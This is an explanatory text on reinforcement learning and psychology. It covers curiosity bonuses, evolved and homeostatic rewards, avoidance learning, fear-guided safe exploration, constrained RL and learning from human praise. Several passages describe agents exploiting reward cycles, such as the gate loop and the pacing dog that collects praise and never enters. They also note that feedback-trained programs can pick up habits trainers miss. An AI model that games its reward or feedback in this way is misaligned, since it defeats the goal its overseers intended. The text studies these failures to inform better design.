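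Once the agent had collected the rewards it knew how to get, the successful bonus often led it to keep jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations may have stayed novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent had experienced them less often than safe ones. The bonus did not help in *Pitfall!*, where the agent never found a positive reward.

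More recently, researchers have added similar bonuses when training language models. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained a model with four billion parameters on mathematics problems. It earned reward for correct answers, plus a bonus for answers that it had itself considered unlikely:

*i* = −(1/*T*) Σ log π(token)

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the answer and π(token) is the probability the model gave to each one. The researchers capped the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward to keep the model from writing improbable nonsense. The average score on four sets of problems rose from 48.2 to 50.6.

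The improvement depended on removing the bonus partway through training. With a constant bonus, the average stayed at 48.2. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly warns that a lasting bonus can draw the agent away from the best policy for the task. Novelty bonuses don't usually have the form that the shaping theorem requires.

Amayuelas and colleagues object to calling such a bonus curiosity. In their view, a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond, chooses actions that should improve those predictions, and keeps what it learns. The bonus depends only on the model's own output. They seem right, since an unlikely answer may teach the model nothing about the world. The bonus is closer to a reward for rarely visited states and can be useful for the same reason.

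### Rewards selected by evolution

An animal's genes spread through its offspring, but what it experiences as rewarding is food, warmth or something new to look at. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, explain this difference by separating the reward an agent learns from and the fitness by which evolution judges it. The best reward function *r*\* is the one whose learners achieve the highest fitness on average:

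*r*\* = the *r* that maximises E[F(*h*)]

Here *h* is the history of an agent that learns from *r* over its lifetime, and F(*h*) is the fitness it achieves. The average is over the environments in which the agent might be born.

In their first simulation, a Q-learning agent lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differed between lifetimes. Each time the agent ate, it gained one point of fitness and was not hungry for one step. Drinking added no fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. After drinking, it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

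Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent lost 0.04 more reward per step if it was also thirsty, although thirst did not affect fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way. If only eating is rewarded, Q-learning gives drinking value only after the value of food has spread back to the water. With a penalty for thirst, the agent learns much sooner to drink. If the penalty was too large, the agent avoided thirst but didn't eat often enough.

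A second simulation produced something like curiosity. Food was inside two boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat at once before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalised a hungry agent less when a box was half open. Agents with this reward practised opening the empty boxes and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared, while agents with a fitness-based reward only then started learning to open them.

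For a designer, fitness corresponds to the goal and *r* to the training reward. The best training reward can differ from the goal because the learner has limits. With unlimited time, Q-learning could discover on its own that drinking leads to food, and the extra penalty would add little. The shaping theorem guarantees that the policy that is best in the long run stays best, whereas Singh and colleagues choose a reward by what the agent achieves within its lifetime.

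Their method needs many simulated lifetimes and a measure of fitness, so the designer must still specify the goal. An evolved reward can also become outdated. If thirst no longer prevented eating, these agents would still waste time drinking. Evolution may have made it rewarding in the same way to receive other people's approval, or even to sanction what one's group sanctions, but the simulations do not test this.

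### Rewards tied to bodily need

The thirst penalty is fixed, but the reward an animal gets from a drink depends on how much water it already has. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin set out in 2014, calculates reward from the state of the body. Each need has a set point *h*\*, the level the body tries to maintain. In a simple version with one need, the drive D grows with the distance from that level, and the reward is the reduction in drive:

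D(*h*) = (*h*\* − *h*)²

*r* = D(*h* now) − D(*h* next)

Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and a meal adds 2. At a level of 4, the meal reduces the drive from 36 to 16, so the reward is 20. At 8, the same meal gives a reward of 4, and at 10 it gives a reward of −4, because the animal has overeaten.

This reward resembles a shaping reward with −D as the potential, but without the discount factor. If an animal at its set point lets its drive rise to 36 and then eats to return to it, it loses 36 in reward and gains 36 one step later. With γ at 0.9, the total is −36 + 0.9 × 36 = −3.6, so the animal does better to stay near its set point. With the full shaping formula, the total would be zero and the animal would be indifferent to going hungry. Over a lifetime, maximising this discounted reward amounts to minimising the discounted total of future drive.

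The theory explains why the same food can be rewarding in the morning and unpleasant after lunch. It less easily explains why rats will work for saccharin, which contains no energy. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates from taste how much a food will help, and that saccharin makes this estimate too high. The theory also doesn't explain why a well-fed monkey wants to see a toy train, unless information counts as a need with its own set point, which is close to Berlyne's idea about arousal.

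### A promised prize for drawing

All these formulas add rewards together, which implies that a prize can only make an enjoyable activity more attractive. In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested this with 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised one group a certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon for drawing, gave a second group the same certificate as a surprise afterward, and gave a third group no prize. One to two weeks later, the pens were back in the classroom, and hidden observers recorded how much of their free time the children spent drawing.

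| Group | Free time spent drawing |
|---|---|
| Promised prize | 8.6% |
| Surprise prize | 18.1% |
| No prize | 16.7% |

The children who had been promised a prize drew about half as much as the others. Judges also gave lower ratings to the pictures these children had made for the prize. The researchers called this the overjustification effect. They thought that a child who is promised a prize comes to see it as the reason for drawing, and so has less reason to draw without it. A surprise prize can't become the reason because the child learns of it only after drawing.

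Later researchers disagreed about how general the effect is. In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do not usually reduce intrinsic motivation. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan objected that this analysis had mixed interesting tasks with dull ones, in which people had little interest to lose. Their 1999 analysis of 128 experiments found that tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on a task by about a third of a standard deviation. Praise increased it by about as much, though not reliably in children. In 2001, Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko replied with an analysis of 145 experiments that separated the two kinds of task. They found that rewards reduced intrinsic motivation for interesting tasks in some conditions but increased it for dull ones.

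Both sides of the dispute found that promising people a tangible reward just for doing something interesting tends to make them do less of it later, and that surprise rewards do not. They disagree about rewards for doing well. Deci and colleagues found that these also reduced later interest, whereas Cameron and colleagues found no harm or even a benefit in several cases.

A standard reward learner does not predict the original result. Suppose drawing brings enjoyment worth 1 and the prize adds 2. With a learning rate of 0.5, one session with a prize raises the value of drawing from 1 to 2. Later sessions without a prize lower it to 1.5, then 1.25, and back towards 1, but never below 1. If the learner treats the promise as part of the state, the value of drawing in ordinary free play should not change. Neither version explains why a promised prize would do harm when the same prize given as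 a surprise does not.

The finding offers little direct guidance for most artificial agents. A program that calculates its intrinsic reward from visit counts will get the same result from the same counts whether or not there is also an external reward. A more relevant problem for designers is that a large task reward can outweigh the intrinsic one while both are present.

The finding is more relevant to a learner that infers why someone is offering a reward. Suppose adults promise prizes for 60% of dull activities and 20% of enjoyable ones, and a child thinks an unfamiliar activity has a 50% chance of being enjoyable. If an adult promises a prize for it, that chance falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. The children in the experiment already knew that they liked drawing, so this inference cannot be the whole explanation. A language model might make a similar inference from an offer in its instructions.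 Designers could test this by giving two copies of a model identical rewards, announcing them to only one, and comparing what each does once the rewards stop.

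## Punishment, avoidance and built-in reactions to threat

Curiosity leads an agent towards things it has not tried, and some of them may harm it. Animals learn to avoid harm, but reward explains this less easily than it explains how they learn to find food. In a typical experiment, a dog hears a buzzer and then gets a shock unless it jumps over a barrier in time. Once trained, the dog jumps when it hears the buzzer and gets no shock. But a dog gets no shocks for most of its life, so it is unclear how the absence of a shock could reinforce jumping.

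Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015) describe in *Avoidance learning* how early psychologists treated avoidance, such as a dog jumping before a shock arrives, as a Pavlovian reflex like salivating at a metronome. That doesn't fit, because Pavlov's dogs got food whether or not they salivated, whereas jumping cancels the shock. Behaviourists could not accept the obvious alternative, that the dog jumps to prevent the shock, because it explained behaviour by an event that had not happened.

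### Relief as a reward

In 1947 the psychologist Orval Mowrer proposed that avoidance combines two kinds of learning. First, a dog that hears a buzzer before each shock comes to fear the buzzer through Pavlovian conditioning. Then, through instrumental conditioning, it learns to jump because jumping gets it away from the buzzer and reduces its fear. In this two-factor theory, the dog jumps to escape the frightening sound, and missing the shock is only a by-product.

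TD learning expresses the same idea in terms of values. Suppose the shock counts as a reward of −1, γ is 1 and the far side of the barrier has a value of 0. After several shocks, the buzzer has a value of −1. If the dog now jumps, the error is

δ = 0 + 0 − (−1) = +1

When the dog avoids the shock, the outcome is better than it predicted, even though nothing good has happened. *Safety out of control* (Lloyd and Dayan, 2016) describes this in actor–critic terms. The critic learns that the buzzer predicts harm, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat whatever action produced the positive prediction error. Drug experiments support this division between critic and actor. Animals whose D2 dopamine receptors are blocked still learn to fear a signal but have trouble learning to avoid the shock that follows it.

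In one experiment, rodents seem to have learned to jump to safety from relief alone. They first received unavoidable shocks about ten seconds after a light. The experimenters then switched the shocks off and, at the same time, let the animals jump to safety. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* reports that the animals jumped sooner and sooner over the next 20 trials, although none of these jumps prevented a shock.

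In people, relief also behaves like a prediction error. In *Omissions of threat trigger subjective relief and prediction error-like signaling*, Willems, Van Oudenhove and Vervliet (2025) told 31 people how likely and how strong an electric shock would be, then usually withheld it. Participants found the relief more pleasant when the withheld shock would have been stronger or had been more likely. Activity in the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons matched a prediction error less well. It increased with the strength of the withheld shock, but its increase with probability fell just short of statistical significance. It was also higher after a fully expected shock than after a fully expected absence of shock, although the prediction error should be zero in both cases.

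*A synaptic mechanism for encoding the learned value of action-derived safety* (Macdonald, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that mice released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens when they reached safety. The researchers silenced an input to this area from the thalamus just after each successful escape. These mice avoided fewer shocks than the controls, even in a later session without silencing. In a reinforcement learning model, the difference came from a lower value of safety, not from slower learning about the action. However, the dopamine response tended to grow over five days of training, whereas the error in a simple TD model should shrink once a mouse expects to escape. The overall trend was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence against the TD model.

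### Why avoidance outlasts the danger

If fear drives each jump, a dog that has lost its fear of the buzzer should stop jumping. Richard Solomon and his colleagues tested this by permanently switching off the shock but continuing to sound the buzzer, which normally reduces fear. The dogs kept jumping at the buzzer for a long time.

An actor–critic learner does the same. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first successful jump raises the buzzer's value from −1 to −0.5, so the second jump produces an error of only 0.5. By the sixth jump the error is 0.03, and the fear has almost gone. Fear was necessary for learning to jump, but an error of zero leaves the actor's preferences unchanged, so the learner keeps jumping after the fear has gone.

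A dog that always jumps when it hears the buzzer can't discover that the danger has passed, because it gets no shock whether or not the apparatus is on. A Q-learning agent has the same problem. Suppose it has learned a value of −0.1 for jumping, which takes effort, and −1 for staying, which brings a shock. When the shock is switched off, the true value of staying rises to 0, but the agent's estimate remains at −1 because it never stays.

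Random exploration would eventually correct the estimate. If the agent stays once in every 100 trials, its estimate for staying rises to −0.5, −0.25, −0.125 and then −0.06. After these four tries, or about 400 trials, staying looks better than jumping. But while the shock is on, the same exploration brings a shock every 100 trials. The agent cannot tell from successful jumps whether the shock has been turned off.

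Animals eventually stop avoiding once the shocks end. The rodents in the experiment with the light kept jumping for many trials, but after 270 they were waiting beyond the time when the shock used to come. Preventing the response reduces avoidance faster. Macdonald and colleagues blocked trained mice with a transparent barrier and gave the warning signal without shocks. When they removed the barrier, the mice made the avoidance response about half as often as before.

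Exposure therapy for anxiety similarly keeps a patient in contact with something feared but harmless. Two-factor theory led therapists to continue each session until the fear subsided, because leaving earlier might reward escape. But Krypotos and colleagues cite studies in which patients improved about as much when they ended sessions while still afraid.

### Reactions that compete with learning

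Two-factor theory also leaves out what animals do before they have learned anything. Robert Bolles pointed out that an animal may not survive its first encounter with danger, so it can't rely on trial and error. He argued that animals learn an avoidance response quickly if it matches one of their natural defences, such as fleeing.

These natural reactions can also make things worse. Lloyd and Dayan describe squirrel monkeys that tended to pull at their leash when shocked and kept pulling even when this brought the next shock sooner.

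People have a milder form of the problem. Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, showed 47 adults one of four patterns on each trial, followed by a circle on one side of the screen. Participants could press a key to show which side the circle was on ("go") or do nothing ("no-go"), and had to learn by trial and error which response suited each pattern. With two of the patterns they could win £1, and with the other two they could lose £1. The correct response brought the better outcome 80% of the time, and the wrong response did so 20% of the time.

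Each pattern appeared 60 times. People learned about equally well from wins and losses overall, but they were better at pressing to win than at pressing to avoid a loss, and better at holding back to avoid a loss than at holding back to win. Guitart-Masip, Economides and colleagues (2013) repeated the task in a drug study, *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*. The table gives the average share of correct responses for all participants, those who took a placebo, and those who took levodopa, which increases dopamine.

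| Condition | Correct response | All participants | Placebo | Levodopa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to win | Press | 93.6% | 95.5% | 91.7% |
| Go to avoid losing | Press | 81.9% | 77.6% | 83.7% |
| No-go to win | Hold back | 53.9% | 53.6% | 64.8% |
| No-go to avoid losing | Hold back | 79.4% | 85.6% | 77.3% |

In the placebo group, people were 18 percentage points better at pressing and 32 points worse at holding back when they stood to win rather than lose. With levodopa, these differences fell to 8 and 12.5 points. Much of the earlier research suggested the bias would grow stronger, since dopamine is associated with vigorous approach to rewards. The researchers think levodopa may have shifted control towards more flexible learning.

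The model that best fitted the 2012 results adds two terms to the ordinary value of pressing:

score(go) = Q(go) + *b* + πV(*s*)

score(no-go) = Q(no-go)

Here *b* is a general tendency to press, V(*s*) is the learned value of the pattern whatever the person does, and π is the strength of the Pavlovian bias. V(*s*) is positive when the person expects a win, which encourages pressing, and negative when they expect a loss, which discourages it.

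Suppose someone has learned that holding back wins 80% of the time and pressing wins 20%, so the values are 0.8 and 0.2. If they nearly always hold back, the pattern is worth about 0.8. With *b* at 0.2 and π at 0.6, pressing scores 0.2 + 0.2 + (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.88, compared with 0.8 for holding back, so they are more likely to press despite having learned the right values. The urge to press gets stronger as performance improves, because the pattern then predicts more wins. A model that instead allowed wins and losses to have different strengths explained the results less well.

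Krypotos and colleagues found a related bias even when avoidance had no benefit. People first learned that one shape signalled a shock and another did not. The experimenters then removed the electrodes and measured how fast people made symbolic approach and avoidance responses. People were faster when they had to avoid the shock-related shape and approach the other than when they had to do the reverse.

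These biases usually help, because getting food normally requires action and the best way to avoid being run over is to stay off the road. They do harm when a pedestrian freezes in front of a car or a hunter moves too soon. The Brelands' pigs, which rooted at coins they had to deliver for food, had much the same problem as people who press when they should wait.

### Fear as a guide for exploration

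An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns that a cliff is dangerous by falling off it, but a single fall may destroy a real robot. A learned fear signal could discourage the agent from approaching the edge before it has tried every action there.

*Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a separate set of values for actions that are consistently harmful. If the agent chooses such an action while learning a new task, the program usually blocks it and makes the agent pick one whose value in this set is at least average. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), a memory of harmful situations instead produces a negative intrinsic reward. After a few examples, this reward deterred the agent from states that ended its run.

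An agent should also become less cautious as it learns. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism for this in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*. According to the review *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, it uses a running average of the size of recent prediction errors, as in Pearce and Hall's theory of attention. A Pavlovian fear system, which favours withdrawal, has more influence when errors are large, and instrumental learning takes over as they shrink. One possible weakness is that an agent makes no errors about places it never visits, so its average error could fall while it still knows nothing about the places it fears.

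Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, tested a Pavlovian bias on four simulated agents searching for a radio transmitter. The map was a grid of 24 by 36 one-metre squares with walls, openings called gates, and areas without GPS. Each attempt ended when the agents' combined measurements could locate the transmitter to within half a metre. The reward was 100 for finding the transmitter and 8 for entering a gate from an area without a clear line to it. The penalty was 1.2 for a collision and 8 for entering an area without GPS.

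The agents learned action values by Q-learning and a separate value V(*s*) for each position. When choosing an action, they used the score

score(*a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) + *g*(*s*, *a*)

where *g* is +|V(*s*)| if the action leads through a gate in the useful direction, −|V(*s*)| if it leads into an area without GPS, and 0 otherwise. The bias has to differ between actions, because adding the same number to every score would not affect the choice.

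Shan and colleagues compared four versions of the agents: Q-learning alone, Q-learning with the Pavlovian bias, Q-learning with Dyna-style planning, and all three together. Over 40 simulations, the full version settled on a good policy fastest, after about 200 attempts. Agents with planning but no bias also found the transmitter, but their routes skirted the area without GPS. Agents with all three turned away well before reaching that area. By the end of training, after 1,200 attempts, agents with the bias but no planning needed only 31 steps.

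Another signal increased the penalty for each step as the battery ran down and time passed. This sped up learning in all four versions, so some of the improvement over plain Q-learning could come from a simple penalty for delay.

The results support using a bias when the designer already knows which cues matter. They provide less evidence about learning what to fear, because Shan and colleagues set the cue rewards by hand and assumed that the agents had already learned what the cues meant. They also tested the agents on only one map, with fixed starting positions.

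Another problem is that the gate reward allows a positive reward cycle. Under the published formula, an agent could repeatedly step out of a gate and back in, earning 8 every two steps. With the discount factor of 0.98, doing this forever would be worth about 200 before the penalties for time and battery use, twice the reward for finding the transmitter. The trained agents did not fall into this cycle.

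### Putting a limit on harm

A penalty requires the designer to decide how much reward would make up for a given amount of harm. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer set a limit on expected harm instead:

maximise E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

subject to E[C₁ + γC₂ + γ²C₃ + …] ≤ *d*

R is the task reward, as before. C is a separate count of harm, which could include collisions, falls or broken norms, and *d* is the most harm the designer will accept.

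Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 10 for taking a short route with a 4% chance of a collision, or 8 for a long route with a 1% chance. If each collision carries a penalty of 100, the short route is worth 10 − 4 = 6 on average and the long one 8 − 1 = 7, so the robot takes the long route. If the rewards for deliveries then double, the routes are worth 16 and 15. The robot switches to the short route, and its collision rate quadruples although collisions are no less harmful. A limit of 2% on the average collision rate would prevent this, because the robot could take the short route on at most a third of its trips, however large the rewards.

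Programs often enforce such a limit by learning how heavily to penalize harm. They train the agent on R − λC, raising λ when measured harm exceeds *d* and lowering it when harm falls below *d*. (This λ is unrelated to the earlier ones.) In the example, λ would settle at about 67 with the original payments and 133 after they doubled.

The limit applies to average harm, so it still allows an occasional disaster. The agent may also exceed the limit during training, because the program raises the penalty only after observing too much harm. A fear signal can work earlier, but by itself it doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety.

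*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines the two. Its driving agent maximises task reward while keeping its average fear below a bound F₀, using a learned penalty weight λ on fear. The method allows some fear because an agent that never accepted any risk could hardly drive. The bound limits actual harm only if the fear signal predicts harm accurately, since an agent that failed to recognise a danger could satisfy the constraint and still crash.

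### The cost of caution

People sometimes give up rewards to avoid a stimulus they have learned to fear, even when it no longer signals harm. In *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli and the temporal dynamics*, participants did this less when the reward was high and as the task went on. But they still often chose avoidance at the end, although nothing unpleasant had happened in 324 trials.

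Artificial agents can have similar problems. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, lowering the fear threshold produced behaviour that the researchers compared to generalised anxiety disorder. The 2019 method for blocking harmful actions has the same trade-off, since a very strict threshold restricts exploration and a very loose one gives little protection.

An animal can also give up on avoidance. Dogs that had received inescapable shocks were later slow to escape shocks even when escape was possible. Lloyd and Dayan describe a model in which the dogs generalise from the first situation to the second and so expect little benefit from trying anything. A robot trained on too many impossible tasks might similarly learn to assign little value to acting, even on tasks it could complete.

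Designers therefore need to measure the reward an agent gives up as well as the harm it avoids. A low accident rate does not show that the agent's estimates of danger are correct, just as a dog's successful jumps do not show that the shock is still on. Designers can check these estimates in a simulator, where mistakes do no real harm, by making the agent take the actions it avoids. This would correct the estimates much as the transparent barrier did for the mice, if the simulator represents the danger accurately.

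## Praise and blame from people: reward or message

Unlike the shock in the avoidance experiments, which came from an apparatus, a scolding comes from a person who wants the learner to do something. Suppose a father scolds his daughter for keeping her toys from a playmate. She could learn that hoarding toys brings scoldings, or that her father thinks she should share. Either lesson will make her share while he is watching. But if she only wants to avoid scoldings, she has no reason to share once he has left.

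Learners could therefore treat praise and blame as things to collect or avoid, like food and shocks (the reward view), or as evidence about what the teacher wants (the message view). In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that people mostly give and interpret praise and blame as messages, and that this explains several failures of the reward view. Psychologists who applied conditioning to child-rearing in the 1950s and 1960s had limited success, and the field moved on to observation and instruction. Biologists expected animals to reward and punish one another often but found surprisingly few cases. Programs that maximise a human trainer's feedback often unlearn what they were taught or pick up habits that the trainer doesn't notice.

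A message can also teach more than a reward of the same size. In one of Ho and colleagues' examples, a toddler climbs onto a chair, from which he could reach the kitchen counter and a knife, and his mother scolds him. If he only learns to avoid scoldings, he learns to stay off chairs. If he asks himself why she scolded him, he may work out that she doesn't want him on the counter or near the knife either.

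### Two learners and a pacing dog

Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), wrote each view as a learner. The reward-maximiser gives every action a value and picks the action with the highest:

Q(*s*, *a*) = *f* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′)

This is the usual equation for the best policy, with the teacher's feedback *f* in place of the reward.

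The message learner assumes that the teacher has a target policy π\* in mind and uses Bayes' rule to work out which one:

P(π\* | *h*) ∝ P(π\*) × P(*f*₁ | *s*₁, *a*₁, π\*) × P(*f*₂ | *s*₂, *a*₂, π\*) × …

Here *h* is everything that has happened so far, and P(π\*) is how likely the learner thought each policy was beforehand. The other terms say how likely the teacher would be to give each piece of feedback if π\* were the target. In each state, the learner takes the action that is most probably the right one:

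choose the *a* that maximises Σ P(π\* | *h*), summed over the policies π\* that pick *a* in state *s*

In the experiments, feedback *f* ranged from −1 to 1, and its likelihood was 1/(1 + e^(−2*f*)) if the action was right and 1/(1 + e^(2*f*)) if it was wrong. Praise is therefore more likely after a right action. Silence (*f* = 0) is equally likely after either, so it gives no evidence about whether the action was right.

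Suppose a dog stands on a path two steps from its house. Its owner wants it to go in, and gives it a reward of 0.5 for each step towards the house, nothing for stepping back, and 1 for entering. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, going straight in is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Pacing forwards and back earns 0.5 on every second step, which is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.6. At the door, entering is worth 1, while stepping back to pace again is worth 0.9 × 2.6, or about 2.4, so a dog that maximises reward never enters.

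This is a positive reward cycle like the cyclist's in the section on shaping, and a lower γ or a large enough penalty for stepping back would fix it in the same way. Part of the problem is that entering the house ends the praise, so the owner could also keep praising the dog indoors. If that praise were worth 1 per step, going in would be worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5.

A message learner given the same feedback initially thinks forwards and backwards are equally likely to be right. One piece of praise worth 0.5 raises its probability that stepping forwards is right to 0.73, and a second raises it to 0.88. Stepping back gets no feedback, so these probabilities don't change. At the door, a single reward of 1 raises the probability that entering is right from 0.5 to 0.88, so this dog goes in.

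An owner who rewards only the last step has the opposite problem. A reward-maximiser can eventually work out the value of the earlier steps from the reward for entering, but a learner that treats rewards as messages gets no information about those steps.

### How people teach a virtual dog

Ho and colleagues used this difference to find out which kind of learner people expect. They recruited 40 people online and lost one to a technical error. The participants had to train virtual dogs to walk along a path into a house without entering the garden, on a map of nine tiles. On each of 24 trials, a different dog took a single step, and the participant responded on a scale that ran from a mild shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

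Whether a loop gives a dog more reward than punishment depends on how much the dog minds a scolding, so the researchers asked the participants about this. For example, 32 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by three praises to nothing at all. By their own answers, 36 of the 39 had given feedback that made at least one loop worth repeating. In one loop, the dog walks most of the way along the path, turns into the garden and comes out at the start. On average, this loop would have given the dog 1.2 more in rewards than in punishments.

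The researchers repeated the experiment with 80 people to test whether people use praise as a message but treats as a reward. Half had only material responses (a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit), and half had only scolding and praise of different strengths. Of the 40 people in each group, 36 created a cycle with the material scale and 35 with the verbal one.

Neither view predicted everything people did. When the researchers grouped the 39 original participants by how they responded, 15 rewarded right steps and punished wrong ones, as the message view predicts. Another 16 rewarded a dog for stepping onto any path tile, even in the wrong direction, and punished it for stepping into the garden. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups. Most of the 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task, so they had not simply misunderstood it. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted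 to teach "stay on the path" first, or assumed the dog could tell path from garden.

The feedback from these 16 people weakens the case for the message learner described above, because it did not indicate which action was right. It could still be a message, but it separated acceptable places from unacceptable ones, which is closer to a social norm than to directions for reaching a house. A learner that interpreted their praise as "this step is correct" would misunderstand it.

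Showing people isolated steps may also have hidden how they treat a dog they know. In a second set of experiments, participants trained one dog over several simulated days. The dog improved on a fixed schedule regardless of their feedback, though they believed it was responding to them. After two days of perfect behaviour, it walked the loop through the garden, and people's feedback still gave it a net reward of 0.67. In a longer version with seven perfect days, people still praised the correct steps, but less, and the net reward fell to 0.19, which was not statistically different from zero. Their feedback had become less exploitable, at least for this loop.

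The last three experiments, with 180 people each, used learners that actually learned, and compared four reward-maximising programs with two message learners. People taught nearly all the learners to stay on the path, but got the message learners into the house far more often than the reward-maximisers, which walked back and forth collecting praise. The reward-maximisers' teachers had ten simulated days to notice this, but they did not reduce the praise for steps along the path any more than the message learners' teachers did. In one experiment, the programs that planned ahead, and so exploited the praise best, received slightly more of it. Telling people that the learner was a four-year-old boy did not change the main result.

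The task was not impossible for a reward-maximiser. Simulated teachers that rewarded entering the house and punished wrong steps trained all six programs.

The experiments show convincingly that people's feedback does not suit a learner that maximises it, but they show less directly that people intend it as a message. Someone who meant to offer incentives but couldn't foresee the loop would give the same feedback, and even reinforcement learning researchers make this mistake. People's failure to change their feedback once the loop was visible on the screen counts against that explanation, but they may have seen the problem without knowing how to fix it. Ho and colleagues also accept that the two views can overlap. If praise were a purely arbitrary signal, a teacher could use shocks to mean "right" and biscuits to mean "wrong", and hardly anyone would do that.

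The participants were all teachers, so the results are little evidence of how children or dogs take praise. Other research suggests that people, at least, interpret it. Ho and colleagues describe experiments by Wulf-Uwe Meyer in which people judged what a teacher's reaction implied. If they thought the teacher knew the learner's ability, they took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one, presumably because a teacher praises modest work only when expecting no better. In other studies, people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed that they understood why they were being punished.

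### What an algorithm takes feedback to mean

Engineers who want people to train robots have to decide what a press of the "good" button means. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe several answers, the simplest of which is to treat the press as the reward. One group did this with an actor–critic program and a trainer who gave +0.5 or −0.5. The program learned useful behaviour when the trainer was consistent and did worse otherwise.

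TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, takes the feedback as a judgement of how good an action is, with its later consequences already included. The program learns a function Ĥ that predicts the feedback H by minimising the squared error

Σ [Ĥ(*s*, *a*) − H(*s*, *a*)]²

and then takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future feedback, so the dog's praise cannot trap it. At the door, it compares 1 for entering with 0 for stepping back, and goes in.

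TAMER assumes that a teacher would give an action the same feedback however the learner usually behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Participants watched a virtual dog walk to a goal twice. Some saw a bad dog that cut through forbidden cells, others a dog that avoided them by a roundabout route, and others a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. On the third walk, every dog took the roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people praised its first step when it improved on the bad dog's behavior (an average of 9.8), but criticized it when the dog had taken the same route before (−18.3) or had been good (−10.8).

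The researchers therefore proposed that feedback measures an action's *advantage*, or how much better it is than what the learner normally does:

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the learner nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 1 over its usual behavior and deserves praise. Once the learner has switched to the best action, the middle one has an advantage of −1. The best action's advantage shrinks to 0 as it becomes routine, which could explain why people praised a well-trained dog less and less.

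The experiment's results only partly fit this. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, but people gave it clearly negative feedback. They seem to have judged the dog's step against both its past behaviour and the route they wanted.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) builds on the idea. It is an actor–critic program in which the person's feedback takes the place of the TD error:

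change in policy = α × *f* × ∇log π(*a* | *s*)

The gradient term is the direction that makes the action more likely, so praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. People take between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds to react, so the version for robots applies the feedback to a slightly earlier moment and uses eligibility traces to spread it to moments before that.

One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, the robot learned only three of them and tended to forget. In one test of TAMER, the trainer used a rapid series of rewards to teach the robot to stay still near the ball, then taught it to drive forwards when it saw a cylinder. When both were in view, the robot correctly stayed still and the trainer rewarded it once. It then drove off, because the single reward was smaller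 than the earlier total and so lowered the predicted feedback for staying. In COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely. However, the trainer helped to design COACH and may have taught in the way that suits it.

Policy shaping, which dates from 2013 and differs from reward shaping despite the name, uses feedback as evidence that an action is right. If a person's labels are correct with probability C, and "right" labels for an action outnumber "wrong" ones by Δ, then

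P(action is right) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

With C at 0.8, a margin of two labels gives a probability of 0.94. The program multiplies this by the probability its ordinary reinforcement learning assigns to the action, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It can therefore use people's judgements while pursuing a task reward, without adding the two together. Zhang and colleagues list the method among those that treat feedback as reward, whereas MacGlashan and colleagues describe it as using feedback as evidence about a policy. The formula supports the second description, because more praise moves the probability closer to 1 and doesn't add to a total that the agent could keep collecting.

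| Method | What praise for an action means | Result with the pacing dog's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | An amount to collect | Paces |
| TAMER | The action is good, counting its consequences | Goes in |
| COACH | The action is better than usual | Goes in, if praise affects only the latest action |
| Policy shaping | The action is probably right | Goes in |

The condition on COACH matters because long eligibility traces also strengthen the step back that came before each praised step forwards.

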